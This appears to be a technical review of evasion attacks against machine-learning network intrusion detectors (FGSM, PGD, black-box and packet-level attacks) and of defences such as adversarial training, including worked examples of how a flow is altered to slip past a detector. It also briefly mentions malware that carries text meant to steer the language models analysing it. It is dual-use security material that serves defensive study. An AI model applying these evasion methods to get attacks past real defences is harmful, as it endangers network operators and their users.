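# Adversarial training, anomaly detection and input transformation as defences for machine-learning intrusion detection

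## How machine-learning intrusion detectors work and how they are evaded

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a network or a single computer and raises an alert when it finds malicious activity. For a long time, these systems relied on rules written by human experts. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) explains that developers turned to machine learning because written rules often miss new kinds of intrusion and take a lot of analysts' time. A machine-learning detector learns from recorded traffic what attacks or ordinary traffic look like, then judges new traffic by that.

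An attacker can get a learned detector to class malicious traffic as harmless by changing the traffic's timing or size, sometimes only slightly. Researchers have proposed three families of defence. Adversarial training adds altered attacks to the training data so that the detector learns to recognise them. Anomaly detection flags whatever departs from normal traffic or looks tampered with. Input transformation cleans or blurs every input before the detector classifies it. An operator choosing among them needs to know how many attacks each one stops in a laboratory, but also how easily the detector can be kept current as networks change (adaptability), how well it handles attacks and networks its designers never saw (generalisation), and how easily an analyst can work out why it raised an alert (explainability).

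### From packets to an alert

A network detector starts from packets, the small blocks into which computers split the data they send. A sensor copies the packets as they pass, and a program sorts them into flows. A flow is a row of numbers, called features, that summarises all the packets sent between the same two addresses and ports under the same protocol. The features leave out most of the packets' contents.

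*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes each network flow in its experiment by 30 features. These include the flow's duration, the number and length of packets in each direction, bytes and packets per second, the gaps between packets, and how long the connection was active or idle. They also include the flow's ID, ports, protocol and timestamp.

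The next step is to scale the raw features, because their sizes differ greatly (a duration may be 0.2 seconds while a byte rate runs into millions) and the largest would have the most influence on a model trained on unscaled values. Raj and colleagues subtract from each feature its average in the training data and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If packets average 500 bytes with a standard deviation of 200, a flow with 700-byte packets gets the value 1.0. Other researchers scale every feature to the range from 0 to 1. The choice of scaling method matters for evasion because researchers state the size of an attacker's changes in scaled units.

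The model then turns the scaled numbers into a score, or into a class such as "benign" or "port scan". If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert. An analyst investigates the alert, or a firewall blocks the connection automatically.

A signature-based detector compares each flow with a list of known attack patterns. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, note that it gives few false alarms but misses attacks that are not on the list. An anomaly-based detector compares each flow with a model of normal activity and flags departures from it, so it can catch unknown attacks but raises many false alarms. A supervised detector learns to separate benign from malicious traffic using labelled flows. It can recognise variations on the attacks in its training data but may classify an unfamiliar attack as benign. The evasion experiments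 below all target supervised detectors.

### Evasion and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the malicious activity until the model classes it as benign. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest final edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, standardises most of these terms.

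That taxonomy sorts attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and architecture. This assumption is very generous to the attacker, but Vassilev and colleagues justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case. They also classify adaptive attacks as white-box. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs, but knows little or nothing else about the model.

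Gray-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box attackers. A common type, and a plausible one for intrusion detection, knows which features the detector uses and has similar traffic to train on, but has no access to the detector itself. Such an attacker can attempt a transfer attack by training a substitute model, using full knowledge of it to craft adversarial examples, and sending them to the real detector. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries.

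Any detector will fail if the attacker can change the input without limit, because a port scan altered far enough becomes an ordinary website visit. Tests therefore set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed. The limit usually applies to each feature separately, so that no feature may change by more than ε in scaled units. Other tests limit the total distance between the original and altered inputs, or the number of features changed.

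### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest of the standard attacks. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, y the true label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the true label. For each feature, the gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every feature by ε in that direction.

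A detector small enough to work by hand makes this concrete. It has three features, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it calls a flow an attack when the following score is above zero:

score = −2 × duration + 1 × bytes + 3 × packet rate − 2

A malicious flow has duration 0.30, bytes 0.60 and packet rate 0.80. Its score is −0.6 + 0.6 + 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, so the detector raises an alert. Because the model is linear, the attacker can lower the score by raising duration, which has a negative weight, and lowering bytes and packet rate, which have positive weights. One FGSM step with ε = 0.1 gives (0.40, 0.50, 0.70). The new score is −0.8 + 0.5 + 2.1 − 2 = −0.2, so the detector classifies the flow as benign.

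No feature moved by more than a tenth of its range, and yet the score fell by 0.6. The three small changes all pull the same way, so their effects add up: the drop equals ε times the sum of the weights with their signs removed, or 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3). In fact any ε above 0.067 would have done the job. A detector with 78 features has 78 terms in that sum, which goes some way to explaining how changes too small to notice can move a model's output so far. (Whether the attacker could actually send a flow with these numbers is another matter, since packet rate depends on duration.)

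The other attacks that researchers commonly use on intrusion detectors differ in what they try to keep small, and in what they need to know:

- PGD (projected gradient descent) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step pulls the result back inside the budget. Raj and colleagues use 40 steps of ε/4.
- JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack) works out which features sway the output most and changes only those. Against the linear detector it would pick packet rate and lower it from 0.80 to just under 0.67, leaving the rest alone.
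- DeepFool treats the model as if it were linear near the input, and takes the shortest path to the boundary. For the linear detector that path has length 0.4/√14, about 0.11, while the FGSM step covered 0.17.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that still produces the wrong class, by minimising the size of the change and the model's resistance to the wrong class together.
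- ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) needs the model's scores but no access to its insides. It makes small changes to the input, watches how the score responds, and estimates the gradient from that.
- HopSkipJump needs only the final label. It works its way along the boundary towards the original input, and uses the labels of nearby points to estimate which way to go.

Black-box attacks used to need enormous numbers of queries. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues. However, ZOO relies on the model's scores, which outsiders rarely see, so it is hard to use against an intrusion detector unless the attacker owns a copy of the product.

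Other attacks never estimate a gradient. Alhajjar and colleagues altered flows with a genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimisation (a search in which many candidate solutions are adjusted towards the best ones found so far) and a generative adversarial network (a pair of neural networks, one trained to produce examples that the other misclassifies). These methods caused high misclassification rates in eleven kinds of model and in a voting ensemble.

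Real attackers may make very little use of gradient attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. For network traffic, their taxonomy's examples are demonstrations by researchers, such as the evasion attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks reported against a deep-learning detector of malware command-and-control traffic (the messages between an infected machine and whoever controls it). Gradient attacks are best treated as a measure of how far a determined, well-informed attacker could get, but they are a poor guide to everyday attacks.

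### Metrics and the base-rate problem

Researchers report several metrics, some of which can be badly misleading. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious flows that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign flows that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is low whenever either precision or recall is low. Accuracy is the share of all flows that the detector classes correctly. The most direct measure of evasion is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of altered malicious inputs that the detector classes as benign. When a test alters every malicious flow, the ASR is one minus recall.

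Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and gives false alarms on 1% of benign flows. It will flag 99 attacks and 9,999 benign flows, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,098 alerts will be real. The detector's accuracy is 99%, which is lower than the 99.99% that a detector would score by never raising an alert. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

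A defence that raises the false-alarm rate by only half a percentage point would add about 5,000 false alerts a day on this network.

Accuracy can also hide a successful evasion. elShehaby and Matrawy's attack made a neural network with five hidden layers miss every malicious flow. The network's accuracy was still 0.800, because about four-fifths of the test flows were benign and it still classified those correctly.

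### The datasets

Companies seldom publish their traffic, so most experiments use the same few public collections. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 contest dataset that came from a simulated network. UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015 and mixes normal activity with synthetic attacks. CICIDS2017 and its successor CSE-CIC-IDS2018 record staged attacks on test networks. NetFlow collections, named after a flow format that routers export, convert several older datasets to a common set of features so researchers can train a detector on one network and test it on another.

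None of these datasets is a representative sample of real traffic. Alhajjar and colleagues, who used NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, acknowledge that the quality of both is limited by how their makers generated the traffic, the share of attacks in it, and the size of the datasets. Raj and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say that dataset limitations lead to overly optimistic estimates of performance and that models trained on outdated or synthetic traffic often fail on modern attacks.

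The dataset that Raj and colleagues chose, ACI-IoT-2023, is much newer and comes from a setting of internet-connected devices. Only about 27% of its flows are benign, so precision measured on it is almost no guide to precision on a live network. One of its attack classes, ARP spoofing (in which a machine poses as another on the local network), has only five or six flows in total (the paper gives both figures) and one in the test set. The published counts are also inconsistent. The dataset table lists 6,380 flows of dictionary brute force (guessing passwords from a list), but the test set, which is supposed to be a fifth of the data, contains 7,418.

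The timestamp is a more serious worry. When researchers stage each attack in its own time slot, a model that receives the time as a feature can learn to identify attacks by when they ran instead of by their traffic. Raj and colleagues also split the flows at random between training and testing, so flows from one attack session can appear in both sets. A near-perfect score under those conditions is weak evidence that the detector would recognise the same attack later.

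### How easily undefended detectors fail

Raj and colleagues compared how well three kinds of undefended model withstand attack. They trained the models on about 985,000 flows and tested them on 246,283. The first, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which classifies a flow by checking whether its features exceed certain thresholds. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network designed for sequences, but here it received each flow as a sequence of length one, so it had no earlier steps to remember. They call the third a convolutional neural network (CNN), but they describe it as six fully connected layers with no convolution. The figures below are accuracy in per cent.

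| Attack | ε | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.98 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 26.8 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1 | 58.3 | 26.6 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5 | 51.3 | 26.6 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4 | 68.6 | 26.9 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3 | 49.0 | 26.6 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

The random forest scores best on clean data, but its score collapses at the smallest budget, ε = 0.01. Raj and colleagues call this the "False Champion Problem". They describe the budget as 1% of a feature's normalised range, but they scaled by standard deviation, so it is one hundredth of a standard deviation, or two bytes for the packet lengths in the earlier example.

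The forest's collapse is more striking because it faced the weakest attacker. A forest has no gradient, so Raj and colleagues crafted adversarial examples against the "CNN" and passed them on to the forest, while the two neural networks faced white-box attacks. They attribute the collapse to brittle thresholds in the trees, where a tiny change to one feature can send a flow down a different branch. That may well be right, but the timestamp and the flow ID suggest another explanation, which the experiment does not rule out. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a step of 0.01 would shift a flow by about 14 minutes, perhaps out of one attack's time slot and into another's. If that explains the collapse, the test exaggerates the danger, because an attacker who alters packet sizes or timing can't rewrite the flow ID and the sensor's clock.

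It's also unclear what kind of errors the forest made. A model that labelled every flow in this test set benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 of about 0.11. The forest's figures at the smallest budget are 26.8% and 0.116, which looks like total evasion. But Raj and colleagues report that the forest's classification of benign traffic failed almost completely, which is hard to reconcile with those figures without a full breakdown of its errors.

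The accuracy figures are not attack success rates, because the test altered benign flows as well as malicious ones and counted a port scan classed as another attack as an error, even though the detector would still raise an alert. So the 28.7% in the last row does not mean that 71% of attacks got through. The paper's recommendation of the "CNN" deserves some caution, because that model leads only at ε = 0.01. At 0.05 and 0.1, the LSTM is slightly ahead under both attacks.

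Averages hide large differences between kinds of traffic, and the paper is inconsistent about which kind was affected most. Its introduction emphasises reconnaissance (scans that look for weak points before an attack), with F1 losses of up to 78%, against 0.04% for brute-force attacks. The results section reports that under FGSM the two neural networks lost most on benign traffic, where F1 fell to around 0.2 at ε = 0.1, while losses on reconnaissance and denial-of-service floods were moderate. In both sections, F1 for brute force barely changed. Raj and colleagues support the ranking with a robustness score for each class that they call CLEVER, which is below 1.5 for reconnaissance and above 8.0 for brute force. But their formula is the average distance between flows of the same class. It doesn't involve the model, so it measures how spread out the data are and can't show how robust a detector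 is.

elShehaby and Matrawy ask a narrower question: does a deeper neural network resist evasion better? They trained five networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with one to five hidden layers and 78 input features, and attacked each with FGSM. On clean data all five were practically perfect. The table gives recall at growing budgets, with accuracy at the largest budget for comparison.

| Hidden layers | ε = 0 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 |
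|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.700 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.533 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.431 | 0.285 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.539 | 0.325 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.915 | 0.592 | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.800 |

Adding hidden layers did not improve performance on clean traffic and made the network much more vulnerable to attack. At ε = 0.1, the attack success rate was 30% against one hidden layer and 100% against five. The same experiment on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, showed no such pattern, with accuracy at ε = 0.1 of 0.353 with one layer and 0.451 with five. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this difference to the number of inputs. They argue that an image's 784 pixels give an attacker so much room that even a shallow network is vulnerable, whereas with 78 features a shallow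 network leaves the attacker little room and each added layer leaves more.

The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. There is only one network per depth, and the deeper ones are also wider in places (the fourth and fifth each have a layer of 512 units), so depth and size change together. The four-layer network even does slightly better than the three-layer one. FGSM is also a weak attack. In the experiment by Raj and colleagues, switching from FGSM to PGD at ε = 0.01 took the "CNN" from 95.5% to 85.4%, so a shallow network that withstands the single step of FGSM may not withstand forty steps of PGD.

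Both experiments altered feature values directly and sent no packets, so they do not show how much of this damage an attacker could do with real traffic. Even so, the results give little reason to treat high accuracy on clean data as evidence of resistance to evasion.

### Where the defences sit

In their 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues identify three mitigations for evasion that have proved resilient so far. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and is resource-intensive because it requires generating new adversarial examples throughout training. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which yields a mathematical guarantee for some inputs. Formal verification uses logical methods to prove properties of a model's output, but it requires heavy computation. The list doesn't include methods for detecting adversarial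 examples, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that such detection is as hard as building a defence.

NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition for public comment in November 2026. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI". This change follows an executive order on official language, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes.

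Each family of defence acts at a different point between packet and alert. Adversarial training happens before the detector goes into service and changes only the model's parameters. An anomaly detector trained on normal traffic replaces the supervised model or runs alongside it on the same features. A check for altered inputs also runs alongside the model, and can reject a flow whatever class the model gives it. Input transformation happens between scaling and the model. It changes every flow, and on the network with 100 attacks among a million flows, nearly all of those are harmless.

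## What an attacker can change in real network traffic

The FGSM attack on the linear detector wrote three new numbers directly into the model's input, which no outside attacker can do. An attacker can change a feature only by sending different traffic, which must still work as an attack. Researchers sometimes test altered flows that no real traffic could produce.

### From feature space to traffic space

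Researchers distinguish between the feature space, which is the numbers that the model reads, and the traffic space or problem space, which is the packets that an attacker can send. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a flow's duration. An attacker can lengthen the flow in feature space by increasing one number, but in traffic space has to rewrite the malware to pause between messages so that the sensor records a longer flow.

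Getting from packets to features is routine, but getting back is hard. Countless packet sequences share the same average packet length, while some combinations of features match no packet sequence at all. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, treat the problem in general terms, although their own experiment is on Android malware. Write φ for the program that turns traffic z into features x. A feature-space attack finds a change δ that makes the model class x + δ as benign. The attacker then needs a series of real modifications, T, that gives the traffic roughly those features. The result is

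φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term η represents side effects, which are changes in features that result from keeping the traffic valid, whether or not they help the attacker. They can raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally can't work them out in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasion in traffic space can exist only if one exists among the feature changes that real traffic permits, so a detector that withstands all of those changes is safe from evasion. They also prove the converse, that a feature-space attack guarantees a real one, under the much stronger assumption that the attacker knows modifications that can set every feature to any permitted value. Images nearly satisfy this assumption because an attacker can alter each pixel separately, but network flows are far from satisfying it.

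### Which features an attacker can move

The table assumes that the attacker opened the connection and controls only that end of it.

| Feature | To raise it | To lower it | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | Pause between packets | Send faster or stop sooner | Servers close idle connections, and some sensors cap a flow's length |
| Gaps between outgoing packets | Wait | Send faster | The speed of the network and of the attack program |
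| Outgoing packets | Add decoys or split large packets | Merge packets or do less | The attack's own messages still have to arrive |
| Outgoing bytes | Add padding | Leave data out | Packets have a maximum size, and the attack needs its data |
| Packet and byte rates | Add packets or padding | Slow down | Rates follow from the counts and the duration |
| Incoming packets, bytes and timing | Provoke longer replies | Provoke shorter replies | The other machine decides how to reply |
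| TCP flags | Set a flag that is off | Clear a flag that is on | Each flag is 0 or 1, and a wrong one can break the connection |

Protocol, destination address and port are categories with no order from low to high. An attacker could replace their values, but an attack on a web server has to go to that server.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, put the incoming features out of the attacker's reach altogether, because they describe the target's responses. That is too strict for some attacks. When an infected machine reports to a server that the attacker also runs, the attacker writes both sides of the conversation.

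Features also depend on one another. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that an attacker can't lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions, which is true as long as the number of packets stays the same. They also review a botnet attack by Debicha and colleagues that changes only the duration, the number of packets and the number of bytes.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a broader definition of attacker-controllable, which covers 42 flow features. These include the sizes, counts and timing of outgoing packets, but also totals and rates for the whole flow, which partly depend on the victim's replies.

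### The linear example with real constraints

In the linear detector, packet rate is the number of packets divided by the duration. Suppose the attacker sends the same packets with longer pauses, so that duration rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Each scale maps a raw value of zero to zero, so scaling preserves ratios. The flow therefore lasts a third longer, and the packet rate falls by a quarter, from 0.80 to 0.60. Bytes stay at 0.60. The new score is −0.8 + 0.6 + 1.8 − 2 = −0.4, which is further into the benign range than the −0.2 that FGSM reached.

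FGSM's own solution, (0.40, 0.50, 0.70), is harder to send. A rate of 0.70 over a duration of 0.40 requires a sixth more packets than the original flow, carrying a sixth fewer bytes in total. The attacker can do that only if the attack still works with less data.

One feasible action therefore moved packet rate by 0.20, twice the budget of 0.1. Suppose a careful tester allows only timing changes and keeps every feature within the budget. The packet rate reaches its limit of 0.70 at a duration of about 0.343, where the score is still 0.014, so the detector passes the test. But the detector fails at a duration of 0.345, so an attacker could evade it by sending the same packets 15% more slowly. The guarantee that Pierazzi and colleagues prove doesn't help here, because the test left out changes that real traffic permits.

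So realistic attacks differ from feature-space attacks in more than strength, because the constraints rule out some small changes and a single feasible action can cause large ones. The constraints also make some obvious tricks counterproductive, so an attacker who doesn't know the weights can easily make the flow more suspicious. Padding the packets until bytes reach 0.70 would raise the score from 0.4 to 0.5, and adding decoy packets without slowing down would raise the packet rate, which has the largest weight.

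Slowing down also has drawbacks for the attacker. A port scan just takes longer, but a flood that runs a quarter slower sends its victim a quarter less traffic.

### When an altered flow counts as realistic

*SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023), a review of 98 publications, sets two criteria for a realistic adversarial example. The example must be valid, meaning that it obeys the constraints of network traffic in general, and coherent, meaning that it keeps the characteristics its class of attack needs to work.

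A Slowloris attack ties up a web server by holding many connections open for as long as possible. In one example, the original flow sends packets 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds. The first altered flow has intervals of 22 to 28 seconds and still works. The second has intervals of 18 to 32 seconds, which is valid but not coherent, because the server closes the connection during the longest gap and the attack fails. The third has a minimum interval of 26 seconds and a maximum of 24, which is impossible. All three might fool a model, and a feature-space test would then count them all as successes.

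Most attack methods in use are not designed to meet these criteria. Vitorino and colleagues list 26 methods and mark only five as potentially able to satisfy the constraints of a network. Two of the five come from image research and qualify because they alter few features, but they would produce realistic flows only occasionally and by chance.

Pierazzi and colleagues consider which modifications are available to the attacker and what function the attack must preserve. They also require that the result look plausible to a person who inspects it and survive any processing before it reaches the model. The last requirement is easy to overlook. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that one attack's changes to packet timing became less effective after the altered traffic was written to a capture file and read back.

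Recent feature-space tests differ in how much they do to keep altered traffic realistic. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their altered flows may match no real traffic, and leave that problem to future work. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves each malicious flow in steps towards the average benign flow. Without constraints, this can produce negative byte counts or fractions of a packet, so the test adds some, although according to the paper they don't guarantee a flow that an attacker could send. The test also leaves benign traffic unaltered, as a real attacker would have to.

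*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* repairs each altered flow by rounding whole-number features, keeping values inside the range of the training data and putting each minimum, mean and maximum back in order. Repairs like these enforce much of validity but do not enforce coherence. Reordering the values would turn the impossible Slowloris flow into a working attack with intervals of 24 to 26 seconds. The harmless Slowloris flow, with intervals of 18 to 32 seconds, would pass unchanged because none of the repairs involves the server's timeout.

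*PLAA* (2026), which concerns attacks on packets, treats obeying protocol rules as more important than resembling the original traffic. The size of a change is a poor measure of either. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) describes its changes to flow duration as subtle, with averages between 0.10 and 1.05 seconds in one dataset of internet-connected devices. Whether they are subtle depends on the flow, because an extra second matters far more in a connection that lasts ten milliseconds than in one that lasts a minute.

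*NetGuise* (2026), which deals with the traffic classifiers that censors use, finds that simpler evasion methods, even those meant for real traffic, sometimes fool the classifier with inputs that don't correspond to any valid sequence of packets.

### An experiment on packets

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered recorded packets and then checked that the attacks still worked. Their main target was Kitsune, an anomaly-based detector that computes running statistics about packet sizes, counts and timing and feeds them to a set of autoencoders. Autoencoders are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input, and they do this poorly when the input is unusual.

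The attacker in this experiment never sees Kitsune's model or its output. They collect benign traffic from a network they control and use it to train a generative adversarial network, which produces target features that look benign but stay as close as possible to the attack's features. Particle swarm optimisation then searches for packets whose features are close to the targets. Each candidate specifies all the delays to the original packets and all the decoys to insert. For each candidate, the search rebuilds the traffic, extracts its features and measures how far they are from the targets. It then adjusts the candidates towards the best one so far.

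To keep the attack working, Han and colleagues never delete or reorder the original packets. They add decoys that the victim will ignore but the sensor will count, such as a TCP packet whose sequence number the victim has already acknowledged. Under the looser of two limits, the attacker may add one decoy for every two original packets and take up to five times as long. These changes are far from invisible, but many attackers could still accept the extra traffic and delay.

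The table shows the percentage of malicious packets that Kitsune detected before the alteration but missed after it, under the larger budget. The columns differ in how many of Kitsune's features the attacker knows.

| Attack | All features | Half | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet (Mirai) | 99.4 | 98.8 | 83.5 |
| Fuzzing | 98.7 | 98.6 | 82.7 |
| Port scan | 97.7 | 72.7 | 35.6 |
| SSDP flood | 78.5 | 68.8 | 53.2 |
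| Brute force | 71.8 | 52.4 | 49.5 |
| Distributed flood (DDoS) | 55.9 | 41.2 | 33.1 |

Knowing the features helped the attacker a great deal with port scans but much less with the botnet. Even an attacker who had to guess all of them got at least a third of the packets through in every case. The smaller budget, with one decoy per five packets and twice the time, typically lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. The distributed flood was the hardest to disguise because its original anomaly scores were many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other attacks.

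Attack results against Kitsune don't carry over to every detector. When Han and colleagues kept the same autoencoder model but replaced Kitsune's packet statistics with flow features, the botnet attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 38.9%. Across six kinds of model that used flow features, the rate ranged from 31% to 85%.

The researchers then replayed the original and altered traffic on virtual machines. The botnet's scan still found the same eight devices, and every attack had the same final effect, although the floods lost some bandwidth. Most other studies do not include this check. However, the search worked offline on a complete recording, whereas a live attacker has to react to replies as they arrive. A sensor that discarded packets with impossible sequence numbers before counting them would also remove some of the decoys.

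### The dispute over practicality

Apruzzese and colleagues judge how realistic an attack is by five kinds of attacker power: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to alter either the traffic itself or only the features. In the most realistic case, the attacker alters traffic, can guess some of the features, and has neither feedback nor access to the training data. An attacker of average skill could do this with few resources. White-box attacks are unlikely because they require access to one of the best-protected systems on the network, and an attacker with that access could do more damage by simpler means.

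elShehaby and Matrawy go further in a draft of March 2026, which they released to invite comments. They start from the fact that outsiders can't reach the feature vector, which rules out feature-space attacks. Altering packets is possible, but the attacker needs to know how the detector processes traffic and which features it selects, or they won't know what to alter. Nor can they find out by trial and error, since a detector sends its alerts to the defenders. The alterations may also ruin the attack: the destination discards packets with faulty headers, and an SQL injection (malicious database commands hidden in a web request) will probably fail if its text changes. Finally, a detector whose owners retrain it regularly may have changed by the time the attack is ready.

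They examine three published attacks that they consider the most practical, and find a catch in each:

- One adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets. It needs no knowledge at all, but it can make the traffic easier to detect, as padding does in the linear example.
- Another infers the detector's behaviour from response times, processor use and dropped packets. These signals vary with network load, and collecting them takes a long stay on the network, during which someone may notice.
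- The botnet attack by Debicha and colleagues trains a substitute model, but assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

The argument is convincing about feature-space attacks and about detectors that give no feedback, but weaker about packet-level attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy write that existing packet-level attacks lack an evaluation of whether the altered traffic is still harmful, yet Han and colleagues carried out such an evaluation in 2020. Faulty headers can also help an attacker, because Han and colleagues use packets that the destination discards but the sensor counts as decoys. elShehaby and Matrawy also accept that the three attacks could be lethal, which is a much milder position than their title.

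The strongest evidence that an attacker can get feedback from a detector is in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The paper considers a detector that sits in the path of the traffic and drops or slows whatever it classes as malicious. The attacker sends machines behind the detector probes that have the packet sizes and timing of the planned attack but not its malicious contents. Any reply means the probe got through, and silence until a timeout means the detector blocked it.

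Their system, NetMasquerade, learns from this yes-or-no signal. One model, trained on public benign traffic, fills in missing packet sizes and delays, much as a language model fills in missing words. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses which parts of the malicious flow to blank out for the first to fill in. It is rewarded when the probe gets through and penalised for straying far from the original flow or weakening the attack. It makes at most ten modifications to a flow. Liu and colleagues report a success rate above 96.65% in 80 scenarios against six detectors, including some that had withstood earlier evasion attacks.

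This undermines the claim that outsiders can't query a detector, but only for detectors that block traffic automatically and don't inspect packet contents. A detector that only alerts an analyst gives the attacker nothing to learn from. Apruzzese and colleagues had already described the blocking case, and considered it slow and risky for the attacker. The attacker has to know that the blocking comes from the detector, and every probe risks setting off some other defence. Spreading the probes out to avoid this can take days or weeks. How practical evasion is therefore depends partly on whether the operator chooses automatic blocking, which stops attacks sooner but also lets attackers learn what works.

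### Evidence from real use

All the successes described so far took place in laboratories, and none of these works documents a real intrusion in which a person or an automated attack agent used adversarial examples to get past a network detector. elShehaby and Matrawy cite a 2023 paper in which Apruzzese and collaborators from universities and industry could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. Attackers do try to mislead other kinds of AI-based defence. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) describes malware that contains text meant to influence the language models analysing it.

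The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful evasion raises no alert and may go unreported. It would also be hard to recognise in hindsight, because an intruder who slows down a scan to stay unnoticed changes the flow in the same way as the attacker in the linear example, without computing a gradient or even knowing that the detector uses machine learning.

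## Adversarial training

A detector trained only on fast port scans may not classify slow ones as malicious. Adversarial training addresses this by adding altered attacks, with their correct labels, to the training data. The defender, who has full knowledge of the model, generates these attacks with the same algorithms an attacker would use.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss over the training data small. Adversarial training tries to make the loss small on the worst altered version of each example. Madry and colleagues gave this idea its standard form in 2017:

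min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

D is the distribution that the training data come from, E is the average over it, and S is the set of permitted changes, usually all those within the budget ε. The formula describes two nested loops. The inner loop represents the attack and searches for the change δ that raises the loss most while θ is held fixed. The outer loop, which represents the defence, keeps those changes fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered examples. Each adjustment can create a new weakness, so the inner search has to start again with every batch.

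For a linear detector, one FGSM step finds the worst-case alteration exactly. Neural networks are usually trained with PGD instead, which takes repeated steps towards higher loss but can miss the worst case. The network is therefore trained only on the strongest alterations PGD found, and a better search may find stronger ones.

Many experiments on intrusion detection replace the repeated search with a simpler procedure. The defender attacks the finished model once, adds the resulting examples to the training set and trains again. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) calls this adversarial retraining. Retraining works for any kind of model, but the examples target the old model's weaknesses and may miss those of the new one. In a third version, adversarial fine-tuning, the defender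 trains normally for some epochs (passes through the data) and then only on altered examples.

### One training step

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, describe a training loop for a small neural network. Apart from some extra loss terms, each step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 64 labelled flows.
2. Move each flow to a random point within the budget, then apply ten PGD steps that raise the loss.
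3. Keep the original labels, because an altered port scan is still a port scan.
4. Compute the loss on the original flows and on the altered ones, and average the two.
5. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers this average.

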